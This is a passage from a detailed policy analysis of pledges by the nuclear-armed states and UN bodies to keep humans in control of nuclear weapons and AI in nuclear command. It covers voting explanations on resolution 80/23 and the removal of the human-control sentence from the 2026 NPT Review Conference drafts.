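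It is harder to tell whether the working paper is legally binding, but it probably is not. Governments can sometimes bind themselves in international law just by making a public statement, if they clearly intend to be bound. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had done so when it announced an end to its nuclear tests in the atmosphere. "We will maintain" is firm language, and the three governments addressed it to all the parties to a treaty. But they introduced it with the words "consistent with long-standing policy", and governments normally keep the right to change a policy.

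Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, welcomed the promise in its 2025 reply to the UN and called on the other nuclear-weapon states, meaning Russia and China, to make the same commitment. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a US State Department official, had publicly urged both countries to declare that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

### The American declaration on military AI

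The United States also tried to turn the formula into an international norm. On 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, it presented the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Its nuclear sentence, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* printed in full, repeated the one in the working paper but changed "We will maintain" to "States should maintain". The new wording was a recommendation, but it addressed every country, including the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states.

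The State Department dropped the sentence later that year, when it revised the declaration before other governments signed up to it. The November version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, has no nuclear provision. It deals with legal reviews, testing, staff training, unintended bias and oversight by senior officials. Vice President Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and more joined later. None of them promised anything about nuclear weapons by endorsing it, and the declaration is not legally binding.

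The removal did not cancel the American policy, since the posture review of the previous October still stood. The sentence was probably removed because the United States wanted as many signatures as possible, and a country that rejects nuclear weapons on principle might not want to endorse a sentence about "sovereign decisions" to use them. Austria, one of the main supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the revised declaration and later led its working group on oversight with Germany.

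### The summits in Seoul and A Coruña

The next summit on military AI, held in Seoul in September 2024, closed with a Blueprint for Action that again called for human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute decisions on nuclear use. The Blueprint adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Guterres's phrase "until nuclear weapons are eliminated" likewise keeps disarmament as the goal. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) lists the Blueprint with the 2022 working paper and the American declaration as the main international texts on AI and nuclear weapons.

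More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States and the United Kingdom, while China and roughly 30 others at the summit did not, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a news summary based on a Reuters report. The European Union told the UN that all its members had endorsed the document, so France is also a supporter. The Blueprint repeated a promise these three nuclear-weapon states had already made, but nearly all the other endorsers have no nuclear weapons and were stating how other countries should behave.

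Russia rejected the whole series of summits. In its 2025 reply to the UN, it called them "non-inclusive", said they did not take everyone's views into account, and refused to treat their documents as a basis for further work. China's refusal is less clearly a sign that it opposed the nuclear sentence, since it accepted a narrower version two months later.

Spain hosted the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, Reuters reported. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. The United States did not withdraw its Seoul endorsement by declining to sign, so that endorsement still has some weight. But less than three months before the Review Conference, the United States, which had first promoted the formula, was no longer willing to sign the group's general text on military AI.

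### Section 1638

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress passed the section as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which took effect on 23 December 2024. Under the section, AI could compromise those safeguards by affecting how the weapons function, by affecting how the forces check that a message really comes from their commanders, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

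The most useful word in section 1638 is "positive", which means that a person has to do something, such as send an order or turn a key. Suppose that a computer would launch the missiles unless an officer pressed a cancel button within a minute. This would fail the section's test because the missiles would launch if the officer did nothing, even though the officer would be "on the loop" and a government might describe the arrangement as human oversight.

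However, the principle applies only to carrying out a decision. Congress assumed that the President decides, and it said nothing about human involvement in warning or advice. In the same section, it expressed the view that AI tools could strengthen "early warning networks" and make planning more efficient, provided that the military takes particular care not to expose its most important weapons to new risks.

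Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that is part of a statute, so a president cannot simply withdraw it. It is more durable than a posture review but hardly more enforceable, because its wording is "should not" rather than the stronger "shall not", and it creates no offence, no reporting duty and no power for a court to intervene. Congress could have followed a stricter bill, introduced in April 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others, which would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A spending ban is one of the few ways Congress can directly restrain the military.

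### The United States and China

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that they "affirmed the need" to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words and lists them among the meeting's "common understandings". The match suggests that officials had agreed the sentence in advance, since governments often describe the same meeting differently. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

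The two presidents signed nothing, and each government published its own account. Affirming "the need" for something is also slightly weaker than promising to do it. The larger difference from the 2022 formula is that the sentence covers only the decision. A government could let software run the whole warning system, from the first satellite signal to the advice on the leader's screen, and still comply if a person gave the order. The United States had therefore joined a narrower statement than the one it had made on its own, and in return it got China to address nuclear weapons specifically.

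The sentence from Lima was a real gain because it went further than China's general statements on military AI. In its 2025 reply to the UN, China said that humans must always bear the final responsibility and that "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. It did not say whether these included nuclear command systems, and it did not repeat the Lima sentence.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, months after the Review Conference failed. After their September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

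US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported his remarks, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is broader than the one in Lima, because it would apply to a drone strike as well as a nuclear launch. It also requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision by receiving a recommendation and passing it on, which few people would call control. China's phrase does include the word "control", but it refers to human control of AI in general. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence, which both governments did publish, is still the best evidence of what the two countries agree on.

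### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The closest Russia has come to a shared commitment is the statement of 3 January 2022, in which all five nuclear-weapon states affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said they intended to maintain and strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. Keeping a human in charge might be one such measure, but the five did not say so. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that this statement was the last one the five agreed on jointly.

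Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule establishes which person is in charge and was not written with machines in mind. In its 2025 reply to the UN, which concerns AI-based weapons in general, Russia said that humans always remain responsible for decisions to use force and that people should have control over how such systems operate. But it wanted to leave the "forms and methods" of control to each state, and it objected to the term "meaningful human control".

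Russia also used "control" in an unusually broad sense. It wrote that the design should allow "a human operator or an upper-level control system" to step in and change what a weapon is doing, and an upper-level control system could be another computer. Russia's list of ways to exercise control included making systems more reliable, restricting the types of target and testing systems in realistic conditions. An engineer could take all these sensible precautions and still leave the machine to run by itself. If Russia did sign a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, it would matter a great deal whether it meant "control" in this sense.

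Under India's nuclear doctrine of January 2003, only the civilian political leadership, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, can authorise nuclear retaliation. Taken at face value, this excludes a launch by machine, although its purpose was to keep the decision away from the armed forces. India's recent statements on AI are about the military as a whole. It told the UN in 2025 that human judgment and oversight were essential, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Two analysts writing for ORF see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command system in the short to medium term, mainly because political control over the weapons is so important there. The Indian government has not promised to refrain from automating it.

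Pakistan has come closer to a pledge. In its reply, it noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said that it supported this principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon States" to endorse it. If Pakistan meant "nuclear-weapon States" as the NPT defines it, it was asking five other countries to commit while only expressing support itself. It also suggested talks in the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus-based negotiating body in Geneva that has been deadlocked for years. The measures it proposed there included a commitment to keep human control and not replace human judgment in decisions on nuclear use, and a ban on using AI to attack a rival's nuclear command systems or manipulate their data. None of the other pledges deals with such attacks, though an enemy could plant a false warning that misleads even a conscientious human.

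Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily say publicly how it controls them. It has endorsed the version of the American declaration on military AI that leaves out the sentence on nuclear weapons. In its reply to the UN, Israel called for AI to operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control", but did not mention nuclear forces.

The UN report contains no reply from North Korea. The country's September 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command over them, but says that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" may only mean that officers should fire without waiting for a further order, or it could mean that a machine would launch the strike. Either way, this is the only public text from a nuclear-armed state that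 suggests nuclear weapons could be used without a new human decision at that moment.

### How the texts compare

The table groups the pledges by what they require people to control, and compares them with Guterres's sentence and General Assembly resolution 80/23, which no nuclear-armed state supported.

| Text | What people must control | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
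| Working paper, July 2022 | All critical steps that inform or execute the decision | France, United Kingdom, United States | Political promise |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All critical steps that inform or execute the decision | United States | Executive policy |
| US declaration on military AI, February 2023 | All critical steps that inform or execute the decision | United States, as its author | Recommendation, later dropped |
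| US declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons | France, Israel, United Kingdom, United States | Political promise |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | All critical steps that inform or execute the decision | France, United Kingdom, United States | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision | China, United States | Matching public accounts |
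| Section 1638, December 2024 | The execution of the President's decision | United States | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole of NC3 | None | Recommendation by the General Assembly |
| Guterres, April 2026 | The use | Not put to a vote | Appeal in a speech |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions made with AI, in which humans must be "involved" | China, United States | Bessent's spoken account |

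Guterres asked for relatively little beyond what the nuclear-weapon states had already promised. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons and over much of what leads up to it. His sentence was also close to what Xi had affirmed for China in Lima. Russia was the only nuclear-weapon state that would have had to say something new, though its doctrine already reserved the decision on nuclear use for the president.

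Resolution 80/23 covers more than any of the pledges, but it goes beyond the 2022 formula only in the parts of NC3 that a government would not call critical to a decision on use, such as software that schedules repairs or handles routine messages. Three governments that had accepted human control over every critical step still voted against the resolution, so its wider scope can explain only part of their opposition.

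### A president with six minutes

Suppose an AI system merges data from American satellites and radars, rates a nuclear attack as likely and ranks the possible responses. No officer examines the assessment before it reaches the President, who approves the top-ranked option six minutes later. Officers then send the order and crews launch the missiles. A president might have about ten minutes to decide, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*.

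This launch complies with the sentence from Lima, because a person who could have refused made the decision. It also passes the test in section 1638, because the President, the officers and the crews all acted, and Congress did not object to AI in early warning. It would satisfy the agreement that Bessent described, because humans were involved. Britain's promise of "human political control", on its most natural reading, would allow the same procedure in London.

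The launch breaches the 2022 working paper, which requires human control of actions critical to informing the decision. Declaring that an attack is likely must be such an action, and ranking the options almost certainly is too, yet no person controlled either. The launch also breaches the posture review, which required a human in the loop at those steps, and the Seoul Blueprint. It goes against the recommendation in the February 2023 version of the American declaration on military AI, but whether it goes against the November version depends on how well the military had tested the software and how closely senior officials had supervised it.

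In Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. An assessment that no one checked seems to fall short of that, although a government could reply that the engineers who monitor the software provide the oversight. The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" is also ambiguous here, because the software started the process that led to a launch but did not order the launch itself.

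The President kept the formal power to say no, so humanity had not handed over control in the ordinary sense of "cede". But Guterres's sentence leaves open whether the President, with six minutes and a single source of information, was still deciding anything.

If the procedure also required an officer at the warning centre to confirm the assessment and another officer to approve the list of options, the launch would then probably comply with the working paper, the posture review and the Blueprint. It would also be much easier to argue that it complied with resolution 80/23. Nobody outside the system could tell which procedure had been used, because the President's order would look the same in both.

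Even then, the six minutes would be a problem under a separate promise. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in their working paper that they would keep procedures giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The Department of Defense used nearly the same words. It argued that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation, because the United States has durable sensors, with backups, that should reliably detect and identify an attack. None of the governments said how many minutes are sufficient, and the sentence from Lima, section 1638 and Guterres's appeal do not include any minimum.

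## Why nuclear-armed states oppose a UN rule

Five of the nuclear-armed states that declined to support resolution 80/23 (France, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) said in the same statements that people would stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state told the First Committee that a machine should decide. They objected to the resolution on other grounds, some much stronger than others.

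Mexico drafted the resolution and began consulting other governments in July 2025. The Committee can pass a draft without a vote if nobody asks for one, and it passed 14 of that session's 63 proposals this way (United Nations, 2025). France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States asked for votes on Mexico's draft or parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

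Governments gave their reasons in explanations of vote, where each delegation has five minutes to comment on a whole group of drafts. The UN's transcripts are automatic and rely partly on live interpretation, so the wording of the Russian and Chinese statements may not be exact.

| Government | Final vote | Reasons given in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States (jointly) | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
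| Russia | Against | Premature; key terms undefined; too sensitive; inseparable from wider nuclear questions |
| China | Abstained | Too much emphasis on risk; touches on sensitive command systems |
| India | Abstained | No common understanding of the concepts; AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Covers too few of the risks; overlooks differences in what states publish |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None listed |

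Israel and North Korea explained their votes on other nuclear drafts during the debate, but Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from either on this one, so their reasons are not known.

### The benefits of AI

France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers on 31 October. Its delegate said that the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications and repeated the three countries' 2022 promise of human control, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The three countries said nothing else about the draft in this joint statement, and the American delegation only referred back to it when explaining its own votes three days later.

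The complaint is brief, but a serious argument supports it. If a radar falsely reports incoming missiles, software that compares the signal with far more data than an officer could might reject the report in seconds, leaving the president most of the available time to decide. If governments avoid such software because the UN treats AI in nuclear command mainly as a hazard, the resolution could make an accidental war more likely.

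India also said that AI could improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). A week later, Russia argued that AI could reduce errors and miscalculations in weapons systems, but it was discussing the separate resolution on military AI in general (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

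Even some supporters thought the text was one-sided. Switzerland voted for it but wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical failures because the wording seemed to confuse ordinary digital faults with faults specific to AI and might overstate the danger. That paragraph received 94 votes in the Committee, 21 fewer than the draft as a whole.

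In an earlier debate, Mexico's delegation responded to claims about the benefits of military AI by saying that talk of efficiency only reinforces "the vision of more efficient militarization" (Acheson 2025, *Tech Won't Save Us*). This doesn't rebut those claims, because a warning system that raises fewer false alarms is safer whatever one thinks of militarisation.

A better reply is that the Assembly did not forbid any software. A government could install the best warning program available and still comply, as long as people kept control and oversight of it. Australia, a close American ally, voted for the text although it wanted more said about AI's opportunities. Japan, another ally, abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, but praised Mexico's efforts to work with states that disagreed.

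The preamble's omission of the benefits is therefore a reason to want different wording, and perhaps to abstain, but it hardly explains three votes against. Egypt suggested that redrafting would not have helped. Its delegate said Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Egypt has long criticised those states, so its account is partisan, but the three governments did not say in their joint statement what wording they would have accepted.

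### Undefined terms

Russia objected on 30 October, the day before the vote, that states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and that until they did, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations (the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). India also wanted more deliberation on concepts that states understand differently.

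How governments interpret the Assembly's demand matters because it covers all of NC3. A warning satellite has to filter out clutter such as sunlight reflected from clouds, and no officer could approve each step. A government that read "control and oversight" strictly might doubt whether it could automate the filtering, or let software reroute messages while an enemy was destroying the network. A less careful government might decide that its maintenance engineers already provided oversight, and change nothing. Only the cautious government would lose useful tools. No nuclear-armed state mentioned this consequence in the Committee, but it follows from Russia's point about interpretation.

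The third operative paragraph of Mexico's text calls for "common understandings", which leaves the definitions to be worked out later. Mexico wanted the declaration to start states discussing the terms, which Russia wanted them to agree on first. Either order is defensible, but Russia had told the UN earlier in 2025 that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. That position fits poorly with its complaint about the lack of a common definition.

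The Western powers can accept vague terms too, since their own 2022 promise uses the word "critical" without defining it. But a government can decide for itself what its own pledge means, whereas other governments can interpret a General Assembly resolution and quote its demands against that government every autumn.

The critics still have a good case that the demand is too broad, though this is a reason to amend the text. The Assembly could have limited the demand to critical actions, as the 2022 promise does. Switzerland, which supported the text, also found that it ignored what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

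### Secrecy

China found "commendable elements" in the draft but abstained. It said this was partly because some paragraphs touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and did not adequately address the legitimate concerns of all parties, particularly the nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that Mexico had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in what they publish about their command systems. Russia called the whole subject extremely sensitive.

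Secrecy about command systems can help to prevent war. A country with a small arsenal relies on its enemies doubting that they could cut off its leaders before it retaliated. If it published which steps it had automated and where people intervened, an attacker would learn which links to jam and which officers to mislead with false data. A country with many more weapons and spare command posts would face less risk from the same disclosure. China made a similar argument about nuclear transparency in general when it opposed a Japanese disarmament resolution at the same session, saying that states' forces, policies and security differ too much for a uniform standard.

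But the Assembly asked for very little disclosure. It urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish a general policy of human control and left any further explanation voluntary. An attacker would learn almost nothing about the system from such a policy, and every nuclear-weapon state except Russia had already published something similar. Pakistan raised the problem of secrecy but, in the same statement, told the Committee that only humans should decide on nuclear use. Australia argued that openness about nuclear policies and doctrines helps build the trust that disarmament needs.

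Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a statement of principle, though it would be a much stronger one if Mexico had proposed giving foreign inspectors access to the software.

### Who should discuss it, and what else they should discuss

Russia argued that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any talks. It also said it was counterproductive to separate AI from strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. These arguments have considerable merit, because a government may automate its warning system out of fear of a sudden strike on its leaders. To remove that fear, its rivals might have to limit their missiles or missile defences, and countries without such weapons have no such limits to offer.

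Mexico replied in advance to part of this objection by stressing that its draft created no new process or mechanism and cost nothing. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, points out that the follow-up is meant to take place in existing disarmament bodies, some of which already include the nuclear-weapon states. A debate in the Assembly also doesn't prevent the nuclear-armed states from negotiating among themselves.

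Australia accepted part of the Russian argument. Its delegate said the nuclear-weapon states were ultimately responsible for managing nuclear risks and had to be part of any future discussion, and encouraged Mexico to keep engaging them. That seems about right, because although other countries can reasonably discuss a danger to themselves, they cannot remove it without the states that own the weapons.

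Russia preferred to discuss the nuclear uses of AI in a small group, but it was more willing to discuss military AI in general with all UN members. When it opposed the separate resolution on military AI, it suggested holding those talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every member.

Some governments did not even want the Assembly to return to the subject. In the Committee, 7 states voted against the paragraph that added AI in nuclear command to the 2026 agenda, and 43 abstained, including China. Pakistan voted for the paragraph but abstained on the resolution as a whole.

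Pakistan mainly complained that Mexico had left too much out. It argued that AI decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems could escalate a crisis in any region with nuclear weapons, even if nobody connected them to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). For example, an autonomous drone might strike an air base where a rival keeps nuclear bombers, and the rival's leaders might then deliberately choose to use nuclear weapons. Human control over the launch would not have prevented that. But this is a reason to adopt further rules, and the Assembly did adopt a general resolution on military AI the same day. Egypt also wanted wider coverage, including the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons, but it voted yes.

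### Existing pledges and rules that nobody can check

Right after criticizing the resolution, France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their 2022 promise to keep people in control. They did not say that this promise made the resolution unnecessary, but the argument is easy to make. Because they already keep people in control, the resolution would not change their conduct, but it would give their critics another text to quote. It also would not change the conduct of a government that ignored the UN.

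This works only for governments that have made such a promise. Russia has not, and ORF lists uneven commitments among the resolution's limitations. As Australia noted, the preamble to Mexico's text also supports the existing pledges, so a government content with its own policy had little to lose by voting for it.

A related argument, common in arms control, is that a rule nobody can check restrains only those who obey it. No nuclear-armed state made this argument against resolution 80/23 in the Committee, although several made it about other weapons at the same session. On 4 November France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected a proposed treaty against placing weapons in outer space because it did not define such weapons or provide reliable verification (the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025)). India described national moratoria on producing fissile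 material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, as "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable".

The argument would apply even more strongly to software, because a government could secretly change it overnight. A state that insisted on human checks might then face a rival whose automated system reacted faster.

A rival's cheating puts an honest state at a disadvantage only if that state wanted the automation in the first place. A country that leaves the launch decision to its president because it thinks a machine would be dangerous has given up nothing it wanted, whereas a country that gives up space weapons is worse off if its rival cheats. The three Western powers evidently saw it this way in 2022, when they made their promise without waiting for a way to check anyone else's. India keeps a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests despite its doubts about moratoria on fissile material. The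 objection would be stronger against a binding treaty that slowed down warning software, where a few minutes might matter, than against a non-binding resolution.

### The American objection to global AI governance

The United States opposed the general resolution on military AI for a different reason. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the US warned against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. It had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. Acheson reports that in the debate before the votes, the American delegation called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

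The Netherlands, which sponsored the general resolution with South Korea, described it as a gradual process with no fixed endpoint. The main addition that year was three days of informal talks, which answers the charge that the text itself set up a system of control. But an open endpoint would do little to reassure a government worried about where the talks might lead.

Klare considers the American vote against the nuclear resolution consistent with the same outlook. That is plausible, but the United States did not give this reason for its vote. France and the United Kingdom also voted against the nuclear resolution and joined the American explanation of that vote, but this outlook cannot explain their votes because they did not oppose the general resolution.

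## How the sentence on human control entered and left the 2026 draft

The first three of the Review Conference's five draft outcome documents called for human control over nuclear weapons or over the decision to use them. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador and the conference's president, left the call out of the fourth draft, which he circulated on 21 May 2026. The conference collapsed the next day over a paragraph about Iran. Even if the delegates had settled that dispute, they would have adopted a document without the sentence Guterres wanted.

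Before the review, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said governments knew that AI needed guardrails but that the review might not address military AI directly, the online news service Citizen Portal reported. Talks on AI in nuclear command were already under way in Geneva and elsewhere, with her office's support. Her caution was reasonable, because the Treaty does not deal with command systems and the delegates already had two wars, nuclear testing and the end of New START to argue about.

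### Support before the first draft

Several groups had asked for human control in working papers before the conference opened. According to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on Russia's preparations, they included the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and the New Agenda Coalition, six states that press for disarmament. Brazil, a member of the coalition, also asked for it in its own paper.

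The general debate was mostly about other things. In Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), Ray Acheson describes a first week of quarrels over Iran, Ukraine and American nuclear weapons in Europe, with little sense of urgency. But countries that agree on little else about nuclear weapons supported human control. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, call the support "unusually broad" and name Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of the idea. Cambodia said that nobody could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

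The idea appealed to South Korea, which relies on American nuclear protection, as well as to opponents of nuclear deterrence. The United States and Iran, whose quarrel later blocked the outcome document, were both associated with the principle. The United States had promised human control in 2022, while Iran was associated with it only through a paper from the Non-Aligned Movement, to which it belongs.

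Russia also seemed to be moving closer. In its national report to the conference, Russia said that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by its highest military and political leaders. It added that this approach remained "an absolute constant" as technology advanced. Strategic Simplicity described this statement as apparently new for Russia and expressed hope that Russia might now accept a sentence on the subject.

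The Russian statement is broad, since "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover warning and communications as well as the launch decision. But it describes what Russia does, contains no explicit promise to continue, and doesn't specify which steps need a person's approval. Still, all five nuclear-weapon states had now said something in favour of human control, which made a sentence on it in a consensus document look attainable.

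### The first three drafts

Viet circulated his first text, known as the zero draft, on 6 May, in the second week of the conference. Delegates at the 2022 conference had waited until the final week for a comparable draft, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). Viet wanted to give governments time to bargain, and he kept the text to 13 pages to try to avoid old arguments.

In paragraph 61, Viet called for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times", pending their total elimination. The full wording comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unofficial comparison of the drafts that matches the passages the Arms Control Association quoted at the time. Like Guterres, Viet presented human control as a measure for the period before disarmament and did not mention AI. But he went further than Guterres by calling for control over the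 weapons themselves, not only their use.

The same paragraph contained a call for states to hold "transparent and evidence-based discussions" and work towards agreed measures against the risks of new technologies. One example was the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, which can arise when both depend on the same satellites, so that an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. The other was interference in communications and command systems, a danger Pakistan had raised in 2025.

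Many states supported the sentence on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several thought the draft still did too little about AI in nuclear command systems. Several also wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure human control over decisions on nuclear use.

Viet issued his first revision, Rev. 1, on 13 May. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that it named AI as the technology of particular concern after several states had pressed for this. The sentence on human control now called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". Viet had added the decisions that some delegations wanted covered, but had removed the broader reference to the weapons. He still did not say who had to maintain control, although those delegations had wanted the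 nuclear-weapon states to bear that duty.

Rev. 1 used the phrase "control and involvement" from the 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but applied it only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the steps before and after it. Its wording was therefore weaker than the three governments' existing promise, and about as strong as what the United States and China had affirmed in Lima in 2024.

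Viet also added a line welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on human control, much as the General Assembly had in resolution 80/23. Rev. 1 was easier for those states to accept than the resolution because it covered much less of the command system.

Delegations debated Rev. 1 in open meetings on 14 and 15 May. China objected to wording on multilateral arms control, the United States and Russia opposed a call for no first use of nuclear weapons, and France rejected any reference to the treaty banning them. Russia called the word "norm" in a line on nuclear testing too "abstract". The Arms Control Association's account of the main disputes reports pressure for stronger language on AI but no objection to the sentence on human control, so the sentence was evidently not among the most visible disputes a week before the conference ended.

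Viet issued Rev. 2 on Sunday 17 May. According to a companion comparison (*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, 2026), he now called for "the full and effective maintenance at all times" of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Full" adds little because the text doesn't define control, though the new wording sounds stricter. Viet weakened the rest of the paragraph in one respect by removing both examples of danger, entanglement and interference, but he kept the aim of agreeing measures to reduce the risks.

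He also added a clause on making the most of new technologies' benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation. This only partly answered the three Western powers' complaint that resolution 80/23 neglected the benefits of AI, because the clause covered uses such as verifying disarmament but not using AI to make missile warning more reliable.

| Draft | Date | What people had to control | New technologies |
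|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Nuclear weapons | Agree measures against the risks; AI not named |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Agree measures against the risks, particularly those from AI |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same, and make the most of the benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | No provision | Discuss risks and benefits; AI not named |
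| Last draft | 22 May | No provision | Discuss risks and benefits; AI not named |

### The deletion

On Monday 18 May, Viet invited delegations to comment on Rev. 2 one paragraph at a time, in a meeting open to observers. After two full sessions they had not finished the preamble, and the sentence on human control was in operative paragraph 59. On Tuesday some governments asked for the meeting to be closed. The UN stopped broadcasting, and observers from civil society and international organisations had to leave. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) could therefore follow the discussion only as far as paragraph 14, and governments made any comments on Rev. 2's sentence on human control in private.

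Rev. 3, which Viet published on Thursday, dropped the sentence. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that a single reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" had replaced it, within a longer list of ways to reduce nuclear risk. The nuclear-weapon states would only "explore voluntary measures" from this list, and Viet added that no single set of measures would suit everyone. Elbahtimy called the change "a clear setback" for states that wanted to address AI in nuclear decisions, though he expected it to ease objections from others.

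Viet removed the sentence while cutting the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 clauses to 7. He also removed every reference to New START and a suggestion that states keep their forces at the lowest feasible level of alert, which might have given leaders more time to examine a warning. Because he cut so much else, the removal of the sentence on human control is weak evidence of any special hostility to the idea. Still, the need for brevity cannot fully explain it, because Viet could have kept the central demand in a dozen words. He kept the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and moved it from the preamble to the first operative paragraph.

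Viet circulated the last draft around midnight at the start of the final day. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the draft kept the general reference to discussions on emerging technologies and contained no call for human control. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, mentions the loss of the AI language in describing this draft, but Elbahtimy's analysis shows that Viet had already removed that language in Rev. 3.

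Accounts also differ on how many drafts there were. Viet told the closing meeting he had put forward four versions, and Sethi and Samudra also count four. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, call the last one the fifth. Their count is right if it includes the zero draft, and Viet was probably counting only his revisions. The UN summary calls the final text CRP.2/Rev.4, while Elbahtimy and Rauf call it CRP.4.

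### Whether Russia acted alone

Sethi and Samudra report that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary and that the text was then dropped. Rauf writes that Russia "alone" had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command.

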